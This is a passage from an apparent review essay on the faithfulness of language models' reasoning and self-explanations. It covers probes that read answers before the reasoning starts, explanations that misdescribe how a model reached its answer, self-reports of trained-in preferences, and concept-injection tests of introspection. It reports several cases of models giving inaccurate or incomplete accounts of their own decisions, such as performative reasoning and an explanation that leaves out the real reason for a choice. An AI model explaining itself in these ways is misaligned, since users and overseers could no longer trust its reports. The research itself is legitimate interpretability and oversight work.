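Steering could also make these models defend wrong answers. Some wrote false premises, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and drew the conclusion that followed. Others wrote true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. In the second case, the content of the reasoning can't explain the answer, but the steering vector was also acting on the words of the answer. Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, and had some success predicting its answers but little success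 changing them.

A similar contrast appears in much larger models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) on MMLU, which mostly requires recalling facts, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At each stage of the reasoning, they tried to find the model's eventual answer by reading its activations with a probe, prompting it to answer immediately, and having another language model report any answer indicated by the text so far.

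On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning, well before the text revealed the answer. When asked what people meant by "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had put more than 90% on one option before any of this, and its confidence didn't change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. They suggest that training mainly rewards correct final answers and does little to encourage the model to reveal an answer it reached early.

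On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. To compare the tests, Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and still sizeable, at 0.227, on the harder science questions.

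They also showed that much of the text DeepSeek-R1 wrote on MMLU wasn't needed for accuracy. Stopping the model as soon as the probe was 95% confident, and taking the probe's answer, saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original performance.

But the answer a model would give if stopped early can be a leaning that further reasoning usually confirms and occasionally changes. On a question about the programming language Python, DeepSeek-R1 was heading for an answer that would have been right in an older version. At its 38th step it considered the newer version, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction changed.

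Visible second thoughts are some evidence of real uncertainty. Reconsiderations, realisations and backtracking occurred at about 4.5% of steps in ordinary MMLU reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, and at 2.0% of steps when the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. The difference is clear but doesn't fit the claim in Boppana and colleagues' abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" when the probe finds large changes of belief. The researchers also didn't find that changes in the probe's prediction consistently came before or after changes of mind in the text.

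### From decodable to decided

Suppose a user has a dog and is choosing between two flats, one of which doesn't allow pets. Anyone who reads the prompt can predict which flat a sensible model will recommend, even before the model has processed it. A probe that makes the same prediction from the model's activations may be relying only on information about the dog and the pet rule. The model may not yet have combined these facts, and might do so in its written reasoning.

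This problem is obvious in the tool requests. Some came with an empty list of tools, so it's easy to predict that the model won't call one. Esakkiraja and colleagues' main analysis doesn't compare the probes with a prediction from the text alone, which would serve as an observer control.

Cox and colleagues think their own probes read something broader than a particular answer. When they translated the probes' directions into words, they found general concepts such as "impossible". They argue that it is reasonable to call such a concept the pre-committed answer if its presence is enough for an observer to infer what the model will say. But a sign that a sentence is impossible could also be the model's evidence for its answer. Qwen 2.5 7B shows why this matters. A probe predicted its answers about anachronisms perfectly before it reasoned, yet its accuracy was 75.2% when it answered without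 reasoning and 87.0% when it reasoned first. The information that distinguished the eventual answers was already there, but the model apparently couldn't make full use of it when it had to answer at once. (The instructions also differed between the two conditions, which could account for some of the gain.)

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* uses puzzles with several candidate answers to test whether probes read the final answer or just the next word. As a model reasons, it names candidates that it later rejects. The researchers looked at the point just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet mentioned the right one. They trained one probe to predict the candidate the model was about to name and another to predict its final answer.

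The probe for the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%), and the probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time (chance was 18.6%). So if the next candidate had been the final answer, a successful probe could have been mistaken for evidence that the model had made a decision. The researchers also swapped activations between points where the model was about to name different candidates. In an exploratory test, this changed the next candidate to the intended one in 70% of cases but changed the final answer in only 0.5%.

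In another setting, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* found the opposite. With Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat its baseline by only 23. The first probe could predict the final answer even before the model had named any option. On questions the model got wrong, it predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5%, so it was detecting the model's own answer rather than the correct one.

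The two settings used different models, tasks, probes and positions in the text, and the researchers couldn't identify which difference reversed the result. Their attempt to compare the settings directly failed because some of the probes didn't train properly. The second result makes it harder to explain every early answer as the probe detecting words the model is about to write. It doesn't show whether the answer was already fixed, since different reasoning might still have changed it.

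### Answers that form during the reasoning

Mendi and Bent compared their probes with predictions from the conversation's text alone. Before Qwen3-8B reasoned about whether to speak, a probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 from the text. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976.

The later figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then the activations also carry information about what the model has just written. A probe could find the decision in the words "I should stay silent". The low score before the reasoning is stronger evidence, because the same method could detect an early decision in a version of the model that Mendi and Bent had trained to decide without reasoning. At the same point in the prompt, the probe for that version scored 0.997, while the text alone gave 0.621.

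Reasoning also changed what the original model did. When it should have stayed silent, the model spoke 98.9% of the time without reasoning and 23.2% of the time with it. But reasoning also made the model much more likely to miss the moments when it should have spoken. The version trained to decide directly performed better overall, without giving reasons.

On some problems, models do little better than guess unless they write something first. On the puzzles with several candidates, Llama-3.1-8B was right 17.8% of the time when it answered directly, about chance, and 51.1% when it reasoned. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two other groups whose work suggests that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do well.

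An improvement in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the content of the reasoning mattered. Extra tokens give a model more forward passes before it answers, and Pfau and colleagues, cited by Garcia, found that meaningless filler can sometimes support hidden computation. To rule this out, experimenters have to compare real reasoning with filler of the same length, as Mendi and Bent did. They can also change one intermediate result and see whether the later steps and the answer change to match.

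Recommending one of two decent flats is probably closer to the easy questions. The model may not need to write down any calculation, and it can easily find something good to write about either flat. It would need its written reasoning more if the user asked which flat would cost less over five years, including rent increases, travel and a deposit. An experimenter could then change one year's rent in the working and check whether the total changed. But even if every line affected the total, the reasoning could be incomplete. The model might have left the cost of parking out of the calculation for the first flat because it was listed first, without disclosing that the order had affected the calculation.

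## Whether explanations given afterwards match the cause

An explanation a model writes after its answer can't have helped produce that answer. It may still correctly describe how the model reached the answer, and researchers can sometimes check it against what happened inside the network.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where a model's explanation didn't match how it had reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any working. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had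 to find its own way of doing it.

Claude's explanation correctly proves that 36 + 59 = 95, so it would satisfy a user who only wanted to check the sum. But as far as the researchers could see, it is wrong about how Claude reached 95. Their method captures only a fraction of the computation, so they could have missed some carrying. A person who adds in an unusual way can usually describe her method. If she thinks "36 plus 60 is 96, minus 1", she attends to each step and, on Ericsson and Simon's account, can report it.

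If another model actually carried the one, and had learned to explain sums from the same textbooks, it would give the same explanation as Claude. That explanation would be accurate but not grounded, because the model would have given it even if it had added the way Claude does. Looking inside a model once can reveal that a report is inaccurate, but to find out whether an accurate report is grounded, experimenters have to change the process and see whether the report changes with it.

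### Preferences that nobody would guess

Anyone asked how Claude had added the numbers would also guess that it carried the one. A fairer test of self-knowledge would give a model a way of choosing that common sense can't predict. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in *Self-Interpretability*. Their method was similar to the one used in the study of people choosing between homes, which their colleague Morris had led.

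The researchers invented 100 agents, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. An agent's options always differed on the same five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The agent chose whichever option had the higher weighted sum. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in total, without stating the weights.

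Suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for floor area, 80 for ceiling height, 10 for natural light, −30 for quiet and 50 for walkability. The calculation puts each attribute on a common scale, here from 0 to 1. A large, bright condo might score 0.9, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on the five attributes, and a small, dark, noisy one 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. Their values are

$V_{\text{large}} = -54 + 40 + 8 - 18 + 20 = -4$

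$V_{\text{small}} = -18 + 32 + 2 - 6 + 25 = 35$

Macbeth takes the small, dark, noisy one. A model trained on enough choices like this could learn to choose as he does, but most people wouldn't guess his preferences.

After the fine-tuning, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models 50 new choices for each agent and estimated the weights that best predicted their answers. These fitted weights correlated with the original random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the models had learned the preferences fairly well. In new conversations, the researchers then showed the models more pairs of options and asked how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without letting them state a choice. They averaged ten such answers for each agent.

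Say the fitted weights for Macbeth are the same as his original ones. The model's report and an outsider's guess might look like this:

| Attribute | Weight fitted to the choices | Model's report | Common-sense guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −60 | 10 | 70 |
| Ceiling height | 80 | 50 | 70 |
| Natural light | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| Quiet | −30 | −40 | 50 |
| Walkability | 50 | 20 | 60 |

The self-report correlates with the fitted weights at about 0.58, compared with about 0.18 for the guess. The self-report is wrong about floor area and overstates the importance of light, but it correctly gives quiet a negative weight, which a guesser would be unlikely to do.

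Across all the agents, the real correlations were 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. To check whether guessing could explain this, the researchers asked the original models, which hadn't seen the agents' choices, the same questions. Their answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models also couldn't have been inferring their preferences from their own behaviour, as Bem thought people do, because the conversations where they reported weights contained none of their choices.

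A second round of fine-tuning made the reports more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues showed the models correct reports for half the agents and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also improved for 100 new agents whose preferences nobody had trained into the models, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals, with correlations rising from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The second result is harder to interpret because these weights weren't random. A model could use ordinary assumptions about what Jean Valjean would want both to choose the cereal and to guess the weights, and the second round of training might mainly have taught it to express those assumptions on a scale from −100 to 100.

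The trained models came close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people choosing between homes. But the figures aren't quite comparable, because nobody had trained those people by showing them correct reports.

### Stored self-knowledge

The reports about Macbeth were fairly accurate, and common sense can't explain why, but they could still be ungrounded. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might have made the model choose small condos with high ceilings and, separately, left it with something like a stored note that Macbeth likes them. The model could then use the note to answer questions about how much weight each feature gets, without using whatever drives its choices.

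A report based on a stored note can match the weights a model is using without being caused by them, just as two clocks set to the same time agree though neither moves the other. If an experimenter changed those weights, the report would stay the same. Plunkett and colleagues accept that their fine-tuning may have had the side effect of storing such a note, and they don't claim that their models were introspecting.

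People may store knowledge about themselves too. The woman with two job offers might have said for years that she cares more about learning than money. She can repeat this when someone asks why she took the smaller firm, and it may be true, even if she remembers nothing about making the decision.

### Choices before reports

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau found that a model's abilities to choose and to describe its choices can develop at quite different times. We might expect them to develop together if a single lesson taught both. The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models, whose parameters are public, and tested a 32-billion-parameter model at different stages of its training. They never trained it to report the weights behind its choices.

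| Stage of training | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier stage, the model chose well on Macbeth's behalf but gave poor accounts of what Macbeth was weighing. By the later stage, its choices had improved somewhat and its accounts had improved much more.

Smaller models learned to choose about as well, but never learned to report accurately on their choices. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reports ended up slightly negatively correlated with choices, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain. Accurate reports also don't always develop later than good choices. In the largest Gemma 4 model they tried, accurate reports developed either alongside good choices or not at all, depending on the training settings.

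They attribute the delay to where the model stores its preferences. Information stored in a late layer may arrive too late for the model to put it into words. When they removed the effects of training from one layer after another, they found that the accurate 32-billion-parameter model depended on layers five or six places earlier than the inaccurate one did. They also restricted training to certain layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, which couldn't report accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports markedly more accurate, but training only later layers didn't.

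They then tested whether choosing and reporting used the same parts of the network. For each of 32 new characters, they trained a small set of extra weights on top of the early version of the large model and another on top of the late version. For each set, they estimated how much every part contributed to the model's choices and to its reports. They compared the two patterns with a similarity score that is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. The average score was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

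These scores are estimates of causal influence, so the researchers checked them by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task, then running the other task. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate models to recover the same share of the full effect. This counts against the idea that choices and reports come from completely separate mechanisms. If both rely on the same stored preference, altering that preference should alter both.

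But the accurate models all came from the late version and the inaccurate ones from the early version, and more training might increase the overlap for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Atkinson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing 100 characters within the early version, all with the same amount of training. Reports were more accurate for characters with more overlap, but the correlation was only 0.197. Scores in the accurate group varied widely, so the method isn't a reliable test of whether any one model's reports are grounded. The setting is also narrow, with artificial preferences over five attributes combined by a simple sum.

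Even a grounded report of this kind may not describe a particular deliberation. The models reported Macbeth's weights without stating a choice, and perhaps without making one. They could be describing a standing preference, as the people choosing between homes could have done before seeing any. Such a report helps a user learn what the model tends to favour, but is less helpful for learning why it recommended a particular flat. A model that usually favours short commutes may have been swayed this time by the order of the listings.

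### Training models to explain themselves

Developers could try to get grounded explanations by training models on correct ones. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* that this can produce accurate reports that aren't grounded. They trained small models to report something much simpler than a reason, such as the activation of a single neuron at a particular word.

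The trained models did well on new text. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running, which should have changed any report based on that value. For neurons in the later layers, the reports mostly bore no relation to the new value. The models had apparently learned to infer the neuron's normal value from other information that went with it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

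The researchers reduced the problem by also overwriting the value during training and teaching the models to report the new one. The reports then followed the changes much more closely and were more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali, where the old shortcuts presumably worked less well. But the skill didn't transfer to neurons or layers left out of training, so the models had learned to read particular places and hadn't acquired a general ability to look inward.

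Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, got more hopeful results with explanations of answers, mainly using Qwen3-8B. In one task they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, then asked the model how its answer would change without the hint. They could find the right explanation by deleting the hint and running the model again, as with the sentence about the user's job in the flat example.

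The training explanations described how the model behaved before training, but training changed its behaviour a little, so some of them became out of date. For example, a hint that used to change the model's answer no longer did. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% in a task about whether the model judges people more kindly when they tell their own story, and 63% in one about whether a user's stated role affects which requests it refuses. A model that had only learned to reproduce its old explanations should have kept describing the old behaviour. Guo and colleagues also checked that the new behaviour wasn't just easier for anyone to predict.

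This worked only when the training also penalised the model for drifting too far from its original answers. Without the penalty, its behaviour changed more, and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. To compare the two versions internally, the researchers copied activations from one question into another, at many layers and positions, and measured how far each copy shifted the answer and the explanation. The two shifts correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.527 in the other. Much of what moved the answer in the first model also moved the explanation, which is good evidence of grounding.

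It isn't clear how far this extends. The question names the hint, so the person asking must already suspect it, and a model that answers correctly may still never mention the hint unprompted. The model could also answer by working out afresh what it would say without the hint. That answer would be useful and based on the model's present dispositions, but it wouldn't be a memory of how the model had decided. Guo and colleagues don't claim that their models have any broad awareness of their own computations. They think the method works when the training explanations stay close enough to the model's current behaviour, but one of their experiments, which varied the learning rate, is evidence against that being the full explanation.

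### Whether explanations help predict behaviour

Most users can't copy activations, but they can check whether an explanation helps them predict what a model will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They chose ordinary cases partly because tests with planted hints become uninformative once the hints stop changing models' answers.

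In one task, a model read a description of a patient, said whether he had heart disease and gave an explanation. Five other models then predicted what it would say about a second patient who differed in one or two respects. They predicted once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers did this for 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, and measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

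$\text{gain} = \dfrac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$

Here $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions. If the explanations raise it from 80% to 84%, they remove 4 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 20%.

The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped somewhat on average. They helped most with predicting diabetes (43%) and least with moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit (6%). In one of those dilemmas, GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Both choices spared the women, which the explanation didn't mention.

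Across the models, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. When the models predicted people's incomes, explanations were more likely to mislead if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but no more likely if they differed in race, sex or age. The models may have misled because they find it hard to put complicated judgements into words, since this pattern doesn't look like a general attempt to hide bias.

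Some of the errors came from variation in the model's answers rather than from the explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which doubts that self-explanations reflect real introspection, points out that a model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt, so a single mismatch is weak evidence against an explanation. Mayne and colleagues estimated that for Qwen3-32B, even a predictor who always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of only about 78%. The explanations produced a gain of 36%.

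An explanation can help a predictor even if it doesn't come from the model's own process, because any sensible reason for an answer gives the predictor some information. So the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations helped more for every family of models, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes.

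Mayne and colleagues emphasise the difference, which they attribute to privileged self-knowledge. The similarity is just as striking, since the substitutes provided about 88% to 95% of the benefit. The other models were explaining their own answers. Their task wasn't to work out why GPT-5 had given its answer, as Nisbett and Wilson's observers were asked to do for people in general. An outsider who had studied a hundred of GPT-5's diagnoses might have closed the remaining gap or done better. Part of the gap could come from reasoning text that a model had written and the others didn't have, though the Gemma models, which don't write any, also had a small advantage.

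(The researchers also varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first, so some of these explanations could have influenced the answers they explained.)

### Models as each other's observers

At least one machine study includes a counterpart to the observers who made Nisbett and Wilson's experiments so informative, although critics have complained that such studies leave them out. In 2024 Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They also trained a second model on the first one's behaviour, and according to *Agentic Large Language Models* it still predicted the first model less accurately than the first model predicted itself. This was a demanding control because the second model had plenty of evidence to learn from.

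However, the experiment tested whether models knew what they would do, not whether they knew why. Plunkett and colleagues note that a model could succeed by silently working out its answer and then reporting some feature of it. For example, a model asked whether its answer would begin with a vowel only has to work out the answer and check the first letter. Similarly, a person could predict which flat she would choose by choosing one, and still be wrong about what attracted her to it.

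In 2025 Song and colleagues tested a different kind of self-knowledge and got a negative result. They asked models about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. After accounting for similarity between models, they found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than other models' answers did. Two models trained on much the same text will agree about most sentences, so one model's answers can match the other's probabilities without any special knowledge of that model. This doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues, who had trained their models to predict themselves, but it means that an observer control needs outsiders that resemble the self-reporter. Otherwise, an apparent advantage for the self-reporter may only reflect how different the outsiders are.

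*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) compared models on a wider range of tasks, called Introspect-Bench. A model has to predict a particular word of its own future answer, and which side of an ethical dilemma it would take after reasoning. It also has to identify which of several similar prompts produced one of its answers, and guess a secret word from clues it wrote in another conversation. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

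Models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, and the difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.021$). But Naphade and colleagues, unlike Binder and colleagues, didn't train the other models on the target's behaviour. The result therefore shows that the target had information the other models lacked, though they might have been able to get it just from the target's earlier answers.

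In the ethical dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would choose after reasoning matched its eventual choices more closely than its immediate answers did. This might be self-knowledge, or asking a model to predict its considered choice may make it consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues suggest something similar, because they found that such questions spread another model's attention more widely over the text. If that explains the result, asking GPT-5.2 what a thoughtful stranger would choose might predict its choices just as well.

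The complaint is fairer when it concerns reports of causes. The untrained models that guessed Macbeth's preferences acted as outside observers, but they hadn't seen any of his choices, whereas the observers in the homes study saw 100 choices by the person they were judging. An outsider with 50 of the model's choices and a statistics package could identify its weights much more accurately than the model could, and that is how the researchers worked them out. On a strict definition, then, the model lacked privileged access, because its reports contained nothing the researchers couldn't have recovered from its behaviour.

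A report could still be grounded even if an outsider could match its accuracy. A thermometer's reading depends on the room's temperature even though people could measure that temperature another way. Nor does being more accurate than an outsider prove that a report is grounded, because a model with a stored note about Macbeth's taste in condos would do better than someone who had never heard of it. Observer controls and interventions therefore test different things, and most of the studies above rely mainly on one or the other.

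Researchers could train a model on Macbeth's choices, show an outsider a long record of what the model chose for him, and then alter the model's activations so that it stops favouring high ceilings. They would then ask the model and the outsider how much ceiling height matters, before either sees any new choices. The outsider would have to rely on the old record. If the model reported the new weight, and an equally large but unrelated change had no such effect, its report would be grounded and would contain something the outsider couldn't have known.

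## Whether models can detect their own internal states

That experiment requires altering a single preference inside a model without changing much else, which is hard. An easier experiment is to add something conspicuous to the model's activations and ask the model whether it detects the addition. Lindsey ran this experiment on Claude models in the same paper as his test of inserted words, and several groups have since repeated it on models with public parameters.

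A model could say yes for reasons that have little to do with introspection. Lindsey therefore sets four conditions for what he calls introspective awareness, and each can fail while the other three hold:

| Condition | What it requires | A report that fails only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model registers its moods but has two words swapped, so it says "calm" when it is agitated and "agitated" when it is calm |
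| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | A model says it is a transformer (the usual kind of network for language models) only because it learned that sentence in training |
| Internality | The state affects the description without going through text the model has written | A model steered to talk about bridges rereads its last few sentences and says it seems obsessed with bridges |
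| Metacognitive representation | The model registers something about its state before putting it into words | An experimenter makes "love" the likeliest next word, and the model ends "I am thinking about" with "love" |

Lindsey gives versions of the last three cases. His third condition excludes the kind of self-knowledge Bem described, where people learn about themselves by watching what they do.

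The fourth condition requires a second-order representation, which is a state that represents something about another of the model's own states. For example, a thought about love represents love, while a second-order representation might represent that this thought is present, or only that something unexpected is. Lindsey's evidence that models have such representations is indirect. He asks the model whether it has noticed an injected thought. Injecting the concept "bread" explains why a model would say "bread", but it doesn't obviously explain why the model would answer yes to that question.

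### Injecting a concept

The experiment has five steps:

1. Lindsey took 50 random words and made a vector for each, using the same subtraction that gave him the vector for "bread".
2. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network and would do so on some trials.
3. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.
4. From just before the question until the end of the reply, he added the vector to the activations at one layer. If $h$ is the original activation, $v$ the vector and $\alpha$ the strength, the new activation is $h' = h + \alpha v$.
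5. He ran the same conversation without the vector, to see how often the model claimed to notice something that wasn't there.

Another model graded the replies. A reply succeeded if it was coherent, answered yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last requirement excludes cases where a model writes the word for no reason and then infers from its own text that something was wrong. Opus 4.1 once did this when it denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its normal mental state, and then corrected itself.

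Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models Lindsey tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials with an injection at a suitable strength and at the most favourable layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Neither model claimed to notice anything in 100 trials without an injection. That result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so a successful report probably has a likelihood ratio of at least $0.20/0.03$, or about 7. A "no" is much weaker evidence, because the models often said no when there was an injection.

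The failures depended partly on the strength of the injection. The model usually missed weak injections, while strong ones dominated its reply. After an injection of "dust", for example, it reported a faint speck of dust. Sometimes the model denied an injection while showing its effects. With "ocean" injected, it said it had detected nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey ruled out some simpler explanations. The vectors might have made the model say yes to anything, but they didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. They might also have pushed the model toward whichever answer would let it talk about bread, so he changed the prompt to let the model discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of 50 injections.

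Explaining the setup to the model mattered a lot. When Lindsey only asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 42% of the time with an injection and 20% without, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. Even a successful reply can be mostly confabulation. Opus 4.1 compared one injected thought to someone turning on a light in a dark room full of tools. The experiment can verify that the model noticed something and named it, but not that this description was accurate.

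### Noticing without naming

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models:

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed an injection | up to 53.9% | up to 31.7% |
| Named the concept | up to 13.9% | up to 12.9% |
| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

Each percentage is the highest at any layer and excludes garbled and irrelevant replies. Qwen's detection rate peaked at layer 30 and its naming rate at layer 70, so the two figures come from different trials. Because there were few control trials, the actual false-alarm rates could be as high as 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

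"Apple" was the most common wrong answer for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong answers and 21.3% of Llama's. Other wrong answers also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect more near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean".

Lederman and Mahowald then tried to change how often the models named the concept without changing how often they detected an injection. In the prompt, they replaced the model's usual first reply to the explanation, "Ok," with the concept itself, such as "Bread." This hint increased how often Qwen named the concept by up to 17.7 percentage points and how often it detected an injection by up to 11.4. When the word was in the conversation but no vector was injected, neither model ever reported an injection, even though the word was obviously out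 of place.

In another experiment, the injection stopped before Qwen began its reply. The model still detected the injection about as often, but it mentioned the concept much less, especially when the injection was at a later layer. The timing of its guesses is also consistent with this, since wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply and correct ones came later, after about 43 words at one of the layers.

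They conclude that the models detect something is odd but have no access to what it is. The name comes afterwards, either as a default guess or because the vector is still pushing the model toward the right word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may know something has affected them and then make up what it was.

Some of the apparent detections are also doubtful. With a vector added at layer 30, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked if it could feel that it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked if Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald base their case on layers where Qwen reported an injection in itself clearly more often than it gave any of these other answers. But many of the yes answers may come from a general tendency to say yes to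 strange questions.

### Odd states and tampering

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that models could do well on such tests without introspecting in a strong sense. They require that a model's report depend on something that can't be recovered from the input (privileged access) and that it come from a representation of the model's own states (second-order computation).

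A model can pass a test of whether it detects its own activations without detecting them. Ji-An and colleagues labelled sentences according to a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to predict the labels of new sentences. It did well, which seemed to show that it knew about its own activations. But Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the numbers the network starts with for each word, and it did at least as well. When they used labels that came from the activations but had no connection to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common answer.

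Concept injection meets the first requirement because the text is the same with and without the vector. The second requirement is harder to test. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually large. This rule could be very reliable and would meet Lindsey's first three conditions, but it would not represent the activations as the system's own states.

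Singh and colleagues also tested whether models report injections specifically or unusual states in general. In Lindsey's design, the trials with an unusual state are exactly the trials with an injection, so a model that detects unusual states will seem to detect injections. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues used a "gaslight" condition. They left the activations unchanged and added text such as "You are obsessed with X" to the prompt, telling the model that everything it wanted to say related to X.

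When the only options were an injection or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms on normal trials. But they often labeled gaslight trials as injections. When the researchers added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also did fairly well with two options and failed with three.

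With two options, I think the mistake is partly understandable. A model that has just read that it is obsessed with olives may well be in an unusual state, and "injection" was the only answer that allowed for that. The failure with three options is more serious, because the evidence of manipulation was in the text. Still, confusion about where a state came from doesn't prove that a model can't monitor the state. A man may notice that he is tense without knowing whether coffee or the news is the cause. Singh and colleagues accept this, and also that a model that passed their test might be using something like the threshold rule. They conclude that the existing results don't establish self-monitoring, which leaves open whether models have it.

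### The circuits behind the reports

If behaviour can't distinguish a self-monitor from a smoke alarm, the mechanism might. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for it mainly in Gemma3-27B. (Lindsey is one of them, so this isn't an independent check on his work.)

They found two stages. Some features, which they call gates, promote the answer "no" by default. Features in earlier layers, called "evidence carriers", respond to disturbances in the activations, and more strongly to larger ones. The carriers suppress the gates, which lets the model say yes. Different concepts activate different carriers, but the carriers act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, as Lederman and Mahowald's results would suggest.

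Macar and colleagues also tested whether detection depended on a single direction in the activations that happens to favour "yes". They took concepts that the model usually detected and replaced the part of each vector along the most informative direction with the corresponding part of an undetected concept's vector. Detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing everything except that part lowered detection nearly as much, to 44.4%, so no single direction accounts for all of the detection.

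Gemma's base model claimed to notice an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In the OLMo models, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, fine-tuning on example dialogues didn't help. The ability to detect injections first appeared after preference training, which is surprising because that training can't reward a model for describing its activations correctly. The contrast between better and worse answers seems to matter, since further fine-tuning on the better answers alone didn't produce the ability, and neither did training on pairs in shuffled order. No particular subject in the training data was necessary. This is a guess, but preference training may give the model a firm default of "no" that a real signal can override.

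Models may be too inclined to deny detecting an injection. Assistants learn to refuse certain requests, and many also learn to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% of injections, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. A yes was then about 9 times as likely with an injection as without one, a likelihood ratio similar to the lower bound for Opus 4.1.

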